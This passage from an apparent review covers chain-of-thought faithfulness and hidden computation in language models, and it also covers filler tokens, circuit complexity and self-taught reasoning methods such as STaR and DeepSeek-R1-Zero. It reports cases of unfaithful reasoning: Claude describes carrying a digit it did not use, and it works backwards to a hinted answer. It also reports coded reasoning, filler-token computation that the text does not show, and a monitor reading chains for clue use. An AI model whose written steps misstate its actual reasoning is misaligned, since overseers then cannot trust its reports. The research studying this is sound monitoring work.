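Anthropic's study of 36 + 59, described in full in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate parts of Claude. This second model has 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, then tested the graph by suppressing or swapping those features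 in Claude itself.

The path that estimated the size of the sum gave a value near 92. The path for the last digit worked like a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number that ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The same table entry was active in other settings, including a journal citation for which the model was about to predict the year 1995. When the researchers swapped the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998, so the entry does help set the last digit.

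Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude nevertheless described carrying the 1 because it learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learnt to add through whatever internal changes made its predictions more accurate. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match the method. But Claude gave its description only after the answer, so the case provides little evidence about steps written before an answer.

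In another case from the same paper, the steps came before the answer. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the prompt said that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give that answer. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division moved the output away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's steps ended at those answers instead. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, Claude arrived at 8 whatever the prompt suggested.

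The steps were written in the reverse of their actual order. Tests that alter the text could not have found this, because the 0.8 was a real step and the final answer may well have depended on it.

Tracing gives the most direct evidence of how a model reached an answer, but only for single cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Their graphs can show that a particular explanation is wrong, but not how often this happens.

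Chen, Plaat and van Stein used a related method on two much smaller models solving GSM8K problems. They copied a small set of internal features from a run with written steps into a run without them. This made the correct answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. So in the larger model, hidden states contain at least some of what the steps contribute, and an experimenter can transfer it without the words.

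### Steps written after the answer is settled

Several studies from 2026 look for text that a model writes but does not need. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's hidden states; interrupted the model and made it answer at once; and gave the text so far to another language model, which judged whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

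Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the interrupted model were highly accurate from the start, well before the answer was evident from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. So even on hard questions, GPT-OSS wrote a good part of its reasoning after it had reached an answer internally.

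Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident hardly changed accuracy, and it saved as much as 80% of the tokens on MMLU questions and 30% on those from GPQA-Diamond. Although the models could have done without the omitted text, some of it may still have reflected real reasoning. Phrases in which a model backtracks or reconsiders appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also changed a lot.

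Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, designed three measures that work without access to hidden states. Each compares the probability of the model's answer after its own steps with the probability after a change:

- **Necessity** removes the steps. If the probability hardly falls, the model did not need them.
- **Paraphrasability** rewords the steps. If the probability falls, the model relied on the exact wording, as it would if the text contained a code.
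- **Substantivity** swaps the steps for equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem. If the probability hardly falls, the content did not matter.

To check the measures, Liu and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to have known faults. One copy had the answer in its prompt and wrote reasoning to justify it. Another wrote its steps in a code, and a third wrote about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer. Each measure detected the fault it was meant to detect, although the signal for coded reasoning weakened later in training on one task. The test of the necessity measure was easy because the model could still copy the answer from its prompt after the experimenters removed its steps. A model that has worked out the answer internally may be harder to detect.

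The formula for necessity also needs care. With p₁ as the probability of the answer after the steps and p₀ as the probability without them, it is

necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) ÷ −(log p₁ + log p₀)

A fall from 90% to 10% gives a score of 0.91. A fall from 99% to 90% still gives 0.83, even though the model would nearly always give the same answer without its steps. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each model with its own scores before the faulty training, but a score read on its own could mislead a developer.

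### When the model needs the steps

The best case for trusting written steps comes from problems that a model cannot solve without them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A model that then got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

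METR wrote 131 clues. An easy one might be a professor's opinion, while a harder one gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, METR estimated how likely the model was to work it out without writing anything. Three clues were copied from Anthropic's earlier tests and were similar to several hints in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. The models could use all three immediately. A model doesn't need to write about a clue it can use in one forward pass, so not mentioning such a clue is weak evidence about how it reports longer reasoning.

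By contrast, when the models could use a clue only by writing steps, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which a model plausibly neither showed how it had worked out the clue nor mentioned using one.

This result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR counted a chain as faithful if it contained every major step from the clue to the answer, even if the model gave a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. When METR required models to admit to using a clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The generous definition may be enough for someone who wants to know what a model computed, but not for someone who wants to know why the model computed it.

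METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains, without seeing the prompts, and judge whether each model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, even though the chains often didn't state that the model had used them. An unfaithful chain can therefore still contain evidence that the model used a clue.

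However, METR had added a prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, because without it Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

The finding also applies only while the model needs to write out its steps. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their steps, and Boppana and colleagues could read the answer earlier in larger models. A model may need several written steps to use a clue that a stronger model can use without writing any. Training a model to do without written steps would deliberately bring about the same change and remove the condition under which METR found the steps most trustworthy.

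## Tokens that carry no meaning, and what a written step adds

A written step gives a model an extra forward pass and leaves a result in the text that later passes can use. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, give the model more positions for computation but contain no information about the problem. Comparing the two helps separate the value of extra computation from the value of the steps' content.

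Early tests of filler tokens found no improvement in accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried short rows of dots in 2022, and Lanham and colleagues tried longer rows in 2023, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought. Neither group had trained a model to use filler, so the results could reflect a lack of training or a limit on what filler can do. Complexity theory shows that there is a limit, and that filler may still be useful within it.

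### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with n, the length of the input. Researchers compare transformers to circuits, which are networks of gates that each read some bits (0s and 1s) and output one bit. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each uses the previous one's output. The corresponding quantity in a model is serial depth, the number of computations that must happen one after another because each uses the previous result.

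Four classes of problem matter here. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What can solve its problems |
|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates |
| TC0 | The same circuits plus majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows with the logarithm of n, with gates that read at most two bits |
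| P | Ordinary computer programs with polynomial running time |

Each class contains the ones above it, at least if a single procedure can build the circuits for every input length. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0. Most believe that NC1 is larger than TC0 and that P is larger still, but neither has been proved.

A simple example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For 1011, a serial method keeps a running result: odd, odd, even, odd. A parallel method uses one gate to check for at least one 1, another for at least two, and so on. These gates output 1, 1, 1 and 0. Alternately adding and subtracting the outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means odd. A longer string needs more gates but no more depth, so parity is in TC0, though not in AC0, whose circuits cannot count.

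A transformer that answers without written steps is similar to a TC0 circuit. It has a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position adds, multiplies and compares numbers. If those numbers have limited precision (usually a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length n), a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates can compute each layer, so a fixed-depth circuit can also compute the whole transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers without written steps place them inside TC0.

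Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain why filler does not let a model perform a longer chain of computations. Adding a polynomial number of dots to the input makes the equivalent circuit larger, but its size is still polynomial and its depth stays the same. The dots let the model do more computations in parallel.

Filler could still help with problems inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a slightly idealised transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that blank tokens let a transformer solve more problems when the precision is constant and the model may have different weights for each input length. They could not prove this for precision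 that grows with the logarithm of the input length, because the known lower bounds on the size of TC0 circuits are too weak. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the power of padded transformers depends little on the type of attention or the width of the model, but that constant precision limits them to AC0. *Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that repeating the layers, by contrast, adds serial depth.

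### What writing a result changes

Some problems have no known fixed-depth method. Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and a list of instructions rearranges them. Swapping the first two gives BACDE, moving the last to the front gives EBACD, and swapping the second and fourth gives ECABD. Doing the first two instructions in the opposite order would give AEBCD instead of EBACD, so counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough. Tracking such rearrangements is one of the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that a TC0 method for it would provide one for every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track them in a single pass for lists of every length.

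A model that writes steps can write down the arrangement after each instruction, so each forward pass has to apply only one instruction to an arrangement already in the text. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) generalized this idea by proving that a transformer can imitate any circuit by computing one gate per written token. The model uses attention to look up the gate's inputs, computes the output and writes it as the next token. The result then enters the first layer again, so the whole stack of layers is available for the next gate. They note that a row of dots lacks this property, which would explain why the dots of 2022 did not help.

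The amount of added power depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, obtained these results for an input of length n:

- **No steps:** the model stays within TC0.
- **About log n steps:** the model gains little, and the authors know of no concrete reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.
- **About n steps:** the model can imitate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. This includes tracking the five objects.
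- **Polynomially many steps:** the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

The last two results assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the model normalises its hidden states. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for polynomially many passes would probably be impractical.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, with numbers kept small by taking remainders after division by a prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer all such problems directly. With written steps, a five-layer model can evaluate the expressions and a four-layer model can solve the equations, and neither has to be wider for larger problems. The steps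 are ordinary ones, such as replacing one bracket at a time with its value.

If the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 61 layers, writes 500 tokens of text, the last token can depend on a serial chain of roughly 500 × 61 = 30,500 layer computations. With 500 dots in place of the text, the chain is only 61 layers long.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not show that a model cannot solve any particular problem. A model could reduce a list of 1,000 instructions to one in about ten rounds by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Dozens of layers might be enough for that. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

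Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on serial and parallel tasks. Training on written steps also gives a model more information than training on answers alone, and that extra information could itself explain an improvement. To control for this, they trained some models to predict the intermediate results at the input positions, without feeding them back in. On the five-object task, only the models with written steps did well. The others were mostly right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five options. On a parallel task, adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, models with few layers could handle moderately long inputs without feeding the results back. The information in the steps was therefore enough for the easier task, but on the serial one the model also needed its earlier results as input.

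### Pause tokens

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained models to use filler from the start. They added a special pause token to the vocabulary and inserted it at random places in the training text, so that pauses made up about 10% of each sequence. The models did not have to predict the pauses. In fine-tuning, each question ended with 10 or 50 pauses, and the model's output counted only after the last one.

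Pauses in both stages of training improved their larger model, which had 1 billion parameters, on eight of nine tasks compared with a model trained normally. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, the share of exact matches rose by 18 percentage points. The score on CommonsenseQA rose by 8 points, but the score on GSM8K only went from 7.5% to 8.5%. Written steps have roughly the opposite pattern, with large gains on mathematics and little effect on commonsense and reading. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the additional positions let the model spread its attention more finely over a passage, which would help more with finding an answer than with calculating one. They did not include a separate condition with written steps, so we cannot calculate what share of the gap the pauses closed.

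When the model first saw pauses during fine-tuning, only about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and GSM8K got worse. Giving dots to the normally trained model had no effect. On GSM8K, 10 pauses worked best, and with 50 the gain disappeared. To check whether earlier training with pauses helped even when the model didn't pause before answering, the researchers also fine-tuned it without pauses. That model was clearly ahead on only two tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from the pauses before the answer.

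London and Kanade later tested pauses on parity, using a two-layer model and strings of 20 to 300 bits. Without pauses, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, partly because only the last position in such a model can attend to the whole string. With one pause per bit, every pause can attend to the whole string and act as one of the counting gates described above. But in every version, a model trained only on the final answer did no better than chance at any length. The researchers had to train the pause positions to output the results of the counting gates.

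### Dots on a task that divides into parts

Pfau and colleagues chose 3SUM, a task well suited to filler. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

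There are many triples to check, but no check depends on another. The model can assign a dot to each pair of strings. In one layer, it adds the pair at each dot. In the next, it looks for a third string that completes the sum, so at the dot for 22 and 13, which add up to 35, it finds 75. At the final position, it then checks whether any dot has a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. With 12 strings of three digits each, it scored 100% with filler dots. Without them it scored 66%, which is close to guessing, even though that version made five times as many passes through the training data. With only six strings, the model could learn the task with or without dots. On a second task, 2SUM, the model counted pairs that add up to zeros, but the digits had been shifted by amounts that the input revealed only at the end. The filler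 was a mixture of dots and repeated input. The model scored 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with it and 95.1% with written steps.

To check whether the dots took part in the computation, the researchers froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number.

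The model learnt to use dots only because half of its training examples had written steps listing the sums of the pairs, which showed it a method that works in parallel. When every training example had dots instead, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. In another version, the written steps were more like human working, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. Eight of nine models trained this way failed to benefit from dots, and the ninth made little use of them. Most ordinary written reasoning also has steps that depend on earlier ones, so in 2024 it seemed unlikely that models would learn to use filler from ordinary text.

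### Filler in current large models

Larger models have since learnt to do so without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, credit the discovery to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. In December 2025 Greenblatt reported tests on 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 came from an American middle-school contest, and most of the rest came from Hungarian high-school contests. The prompt included ten example problems with answers but no working. For Claude models, Greenblatt started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model could not reason first.

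Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems this way. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, it solved 51%. It also solved 51% with the problem stated several times or with 300 words of dummy Latin text, and 50% with a row of dots. The model faced the same problems in each condition, and the improvement with the number sequence is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0000004). When it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6%. Some of the reference answers were probably wrong, so its true score may be slightly higher.

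| Model and task | No steps | Filler | Written steps | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34-million-parameter model, 3SUM | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 34-million-parameter model, 2SUM | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45% | 51% | 90.6% | 13% |

Filler tokens help almost as much as written steps on tasks chosen because they divide into independent parts, after training that demonstrates how to divide them. On ordinary competition mathematics problems, filler closes about an eighth of the gap between answering directly and writing out steps. These results are consistent because most of the competition problems have steps that depend on earlier results.

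The prompt described the filler as extra space for the model to process the problem. A reader objected that this wording alone might improve the answers, perhaps because it signaled that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt reran the test, on Claude Opus 4.5 only, with altered descriptions of the filler. The wording made almost no difference, and the gain depended on the filler tokens being present.

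It is less clear what the filler helps with. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and gains were generally larger on a second set that was purely arithmetic. Filler also helped on word problems and on problems that people find hard for other reasons, but a model may fail those because of the arithmetic in them. Greenblatt concluded that the results do not show whether filler helps only with arithmetic.

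Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on expressions with five to seven operations, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on the expressions. Several other models gained nothing on one or both tasks, and GPT-5.5 already scored 98.5% and 99.8% without filler. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on the expressions. The researchers could not insert filler into Opus 4.6's replies, and they warn of a selection effect, in which the replies that contain filler differ from the rest, so this gain is weaker evidence than the smaller gains of Opus 4.5.

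They also tried to strengthen the effect through training, but neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, a lasting benefit from filler. During reinforcement learning, the model developed strong preferences for certain fillers, such as lists of colours and fruits, but they barely improved its answers. Nobody has explained why some large models learn to benefit from filler in ordinary training while direct attempts to teach this fail.

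### What the model does at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks used short systems of equations. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. On such problems, filler roughly doubled accuracy, from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2.

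The logit lens reads a hidden state from any layer by converting it into tokens as if it came from the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 answered at once, the lens showed the intermediate values at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Computation with filler therefore looked more like a single forward pass with extra room, as the theory predicts, than like a written derivation. The chain of steps in these problems is short enough to fit into the layers.

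The researchers then copied the hidden states at the dots from one problem into a second problem with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. The second problem's answer changed in 34.7% of cases and matched the first problem's answer in 6.4%. The model therefore uses what it stores at the dots, although most of the changed answers did not match the first problem's. An automated procedure also recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values from the hidden states across the researchers' tasks, so someone with access to the model's internals can read much of a computation that does not appear in the text.

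Some gains from filler do not come from such computation. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. The benefit remained on multiplication without solved examples. The model could not have been working on the problem at those positions, but the filler may have changed how it distributed its attention or treated positions in the text. A higher score with filler therefore does not establish hidden reasoning.

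### How much a model can do before it writes anything

The percentage of problems a model solves depends on which problems are in the set. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt tried a more general measure, the model's time horizon, which is how long people need to solve problems that the model solves half of the time. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the competition problems without written steps.

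The human times in this estimate come from Claude Opus 4.5 itself, which estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. If its estimates are too long or too short, the horizon is wrong by the same factor. The model also saw each problem five times. Repetition lengthened the horizons of the models that could use it by a factor of about 1.3, which is small compared with the gain from written reasoning.

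Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extended the work to 43 benchmarks. Time horizons without written steps have doubled about half as fast as those for software tasks with written steps, which an earlier study found to double every 182 days. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since then to written reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and some of the 43 benchmarks include questions that test recall. Even so, models can now do more before writing anything than earlier models could.

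### Training on steps that do not fit the problem

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested steps that were well formed but irrelevant, which are closer to ordinary reasoning than meaningless dots are. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using examples that each contained the record of a search by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, followed by the path. These models did much better than models trained on paths alone, but they sometimes wrote an invalid search record before a correct path.

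The researchers then paired each maze with the search record of a different one. Models trained on these mismatched examples did about as well as those trained on the right records, and in some cases better on unfamiliar types of maze. This goes further than the prompting experiments with invalid examples, because the models in those experiments still wrote valid steps of their own, while these models learnt to write steps unrelated to the problem.

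The result is good evidence that a correct-looking record does not necessarily show how the model found the path, but weaker evidence that models can do without meaningful steps in general. A record from another maze cannot store partial results for this one, and the training rewards the model for writing text that does not depend on the maze it is solving. To the extent that the model learns this, its steps work like filler, which can add parallel computation but not serial depth. If mismatched records do as well as correct ones, the models probably did not need stored results on mazes of that size, though they might need them for longer paths.

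Mismatched records still contain positions in a maze and follow the rules of a search, so training on them may teach a model about mazes even though they are useless for the example they are paired with. Pfau and colleagues found that training on dots alone taught their model nothing useful. A maze experiment that replaced the records with equally long rows of dots would show how much of the benefit comes from the records' form.

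In an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, the relevance of the reasoning text did matter. They trained Qwen3-235B to answer two GSM8K questions in one reply, with separate reasoning for each, and scored only the second answer. One version of the reward favoured short reasoning about the second question, which gave the model an incentive to do some of the work on that question while writing about the first, but it did not. Deleting the reasoning about the first question left accuracy on the second unchanged, while deleting the reasoning about the second lowered it.

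The five-object task would be a stricter test of whether irrelevant steps can replace relevant ones. A model that wrote the arrangements for a different list of instructions would have to track the objects entirely in its layers. Li and colleagues found that models without written steps did no better than guessing on long enough lists.

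## Training a model to write its own steps without being prompted

Fine-tuning a model on worked solutions can replace a prompt that asks for steps, but people first have to write thousands of solutions. Starting in 2022, researchers developed methods that need little more than questions with known answers. The model writes its own steps, and training makes it more likely to produce the steps that lead to right answers.

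### Why rewarding answers improves the steps

The training data for these methods contain a question x and its answer y, but no rationale z. Statisticians call z a hidden variable because it is missing from the data, although the model writes it out as ordinary text. A model could write many different rationales for one question, so its overall probability of answering y is a sum over all of them:

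p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z), summed over every possible rationale z

Here p(z|x) is the probability that the model writes z, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that it then answers y. Suppose a model behaves as follows when asked for 23 × 47 (the percentages are invented):

| What the model writes | Probability | Chance of then answering 1081 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct partial products | 20% | 90% | 18% |
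| Partial products with a mistake | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No working | 30% | 10% | 3% |

The model's overall accuracy is 21%. Correct partial products appear in only 20% of all attempts, but in 86% of the attempts that reach 1081 (18 of every 21). If the model learnt to imitate its successful attempts, it would write correct partial products 86% of the time and its accuracy would rise to 79%, without anyone having to check the steps.

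Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, derive the general rule. When the rationale settles the answer,

∇ log p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x,y) ∇ log p(z|x)

∇ is the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest, and p(z|x,y) is the share of successful attempts that use the rationale z. Training on right answers therefore raises the probability of each rationale in proportion to that share. There are far too many possible rationales to sum over, so practical methods use a sample.

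"Useful" here means only that a rationale tends to precede the right answer. A lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a correct answer after sound reasoning, and the formula does not require the steps to be faithful.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned this idea into a loop. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and started with about ten worked examples in the prompt. Each round has four stages:

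1. The model writes steps and an answer for every training question.
2. The researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and ask again. If the new steps end in that answer, they keep the steps and delete the hint.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and use the result in the next round.

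Without the hints, a question that the model always gets wrong would contribute nothing to fine-tuning. For example, one question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the answer, "grocery cart", the model can work backwards and write that the answer should be a place where grocery items go before the checkout. Fine-tuning then treats this text as if the model had found the answer by itself.

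The arithmetic test used the scratchpad format of Nye and colleagues for sums of numbers with up to five digits. Even with worked examples, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without steps. Hints also let the model learn several lengths at once, whereas without them it did badly on each length until it had learnt the next shorter one.

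The other two tests compared STaR with prompting and with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, direct answer | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompted, written steps | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a GPT-3 model about 30 times as large that had been fine-tuned to answer directly (73.0%). It beat direct fine-tuning of the same model by 12.5 points, which is surprising because prompting for steps had helped the largest models little on this test. Zelikman and colleagues reported STaR's best result on the development questions after accuracy levelled off, which may slightly overstate its accuracy. In some of its steps, the model wrote only that the answer must have a certain property and that one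 option has it, without giving any reason. With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, so worthless steps often pass the filter.

STaR still relied partly on worked examples. Its best CommonsenseQA result came from keeping them in the prompt during fine-tuning, and without them accuracy was 69.9%. The starting model also has to answer some questions correctly. GPT-2 was too weak to begin the loop even on arithmetic, and on GSM8K, GPT-J produced usable steps for only 28.7% of the training questions.

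Phan and colleagues point out that STaR neglects hard questions when its hints fail. Their method stores one correct rationale for each question and replaces it whenever the model writes a new correct one, so a hard question keeps influencing training even if the model has solved it only once. The method also learns from incorrect rationales by making them less likely. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, it outperformed STaR and even fine-tuning on human-written rationales.

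### Quiet-STaR

STaR needs questions with answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary web pages instead. The next words on the page serve as the answer, and a rationale is useful if it makes them easier to predict. For example, a short calculation before the product in "23 × 47 = 1081" would help, but most words need no reasoning.

The method adds three operations to normal training:

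- **Think.** After every token of the page, the model writes several short candidate thoughts between two special markers. It writes the thoughts for all positions in parallel, because doing them one by one would take too long.
- **Talk.** The model predicts the following text both with and without the thought. A small added network decides how much weight the prediction with the thought should get, so that unhelpful early thoughts do little damage.
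- **Learn.** Each thought's reward is the log-probability it gives to the actual next words, minus the average for all the thoughts at that position. Training makes the thoughts with above-average rewards more likely.

Zelikman and colleagues applied this method to Mistral 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, with no training on either task and no examples in the prompt. Longer thoughts produced larger gains, and the thoughts helped most with words that were hard to predict.

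These "direct" answers still depended on written text, because the model wrote thoughts before each token of its answer. Accuracy on GSM8K also remained low. The experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to write helpful steps from ordinary text than that this is an efficient way to do arithmetic.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the same principle to a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. A rule-based program rewarded the model for giving a correct mathematical answer or writing code that passed its tests, and gave equal weight to a second reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The program did not score the content of the reasoning.

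For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The update compared each response's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are right and that accuracy is the only reward, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one update can change the model. If only one response is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. STaR, by contrast, discards wrong attempts.

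Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands throughout training, although length was not part of the reward. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

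R1-Zero's training still involved some prompting and human reasoning. Its prompt told it to reason before answering, without saying how. The web pages from its earlier training contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models. However, DeepSeek did not give it a chosen set of worked solutions to learn from.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the finished R1 model on thousands of readable examples. A version fine-tuned on these scored 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the final model reached 79.8%, barely higher than R1-Zero. The examples improved readability more than mathematical performance. Putting worked examples in the finished model's prompt consistently made its answers worse.

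### Steps that a model writes before this training

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learnt to solve new problems, or that it learnt to reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. DeepSeek itself wrote that pre-trained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, had already found such potential without changing the model or the prompt. A model normally picks the most probable token at each position. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most probable first tokens and let the model continue from each.

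Wang and Zhou gave Google's PaLM-2 Large a problem in which Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, except that every second glass costs 60% of that. The model's most probable response was just $60. The tenth response began "We can calculate", included the step 80 − 16, and gave the right answer, $64. To choose between the ten responses, Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices for each token of the answer. This gap was 0.994 for the $64 response and below 0.06 for the $60 ones. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the response with the largest gap contained written steps.

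The method, called chain-of-thought decoding, raised PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2% on GSM8K. A version fine-tuned on instructions and chains of thought scored 67.8%, so the change in decoding closed 86% of the gap. Mistral 7B rose from 9.9% to 25.1%, a larger gain than it made with Quiet-STaR's training, although the two tests used different set-ups. The method helped less on complicated artificial tasks, where the models rarely wrote suitable steps unprompted and needed worked examples to learn the procedure.

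### Counting successes over many attempts

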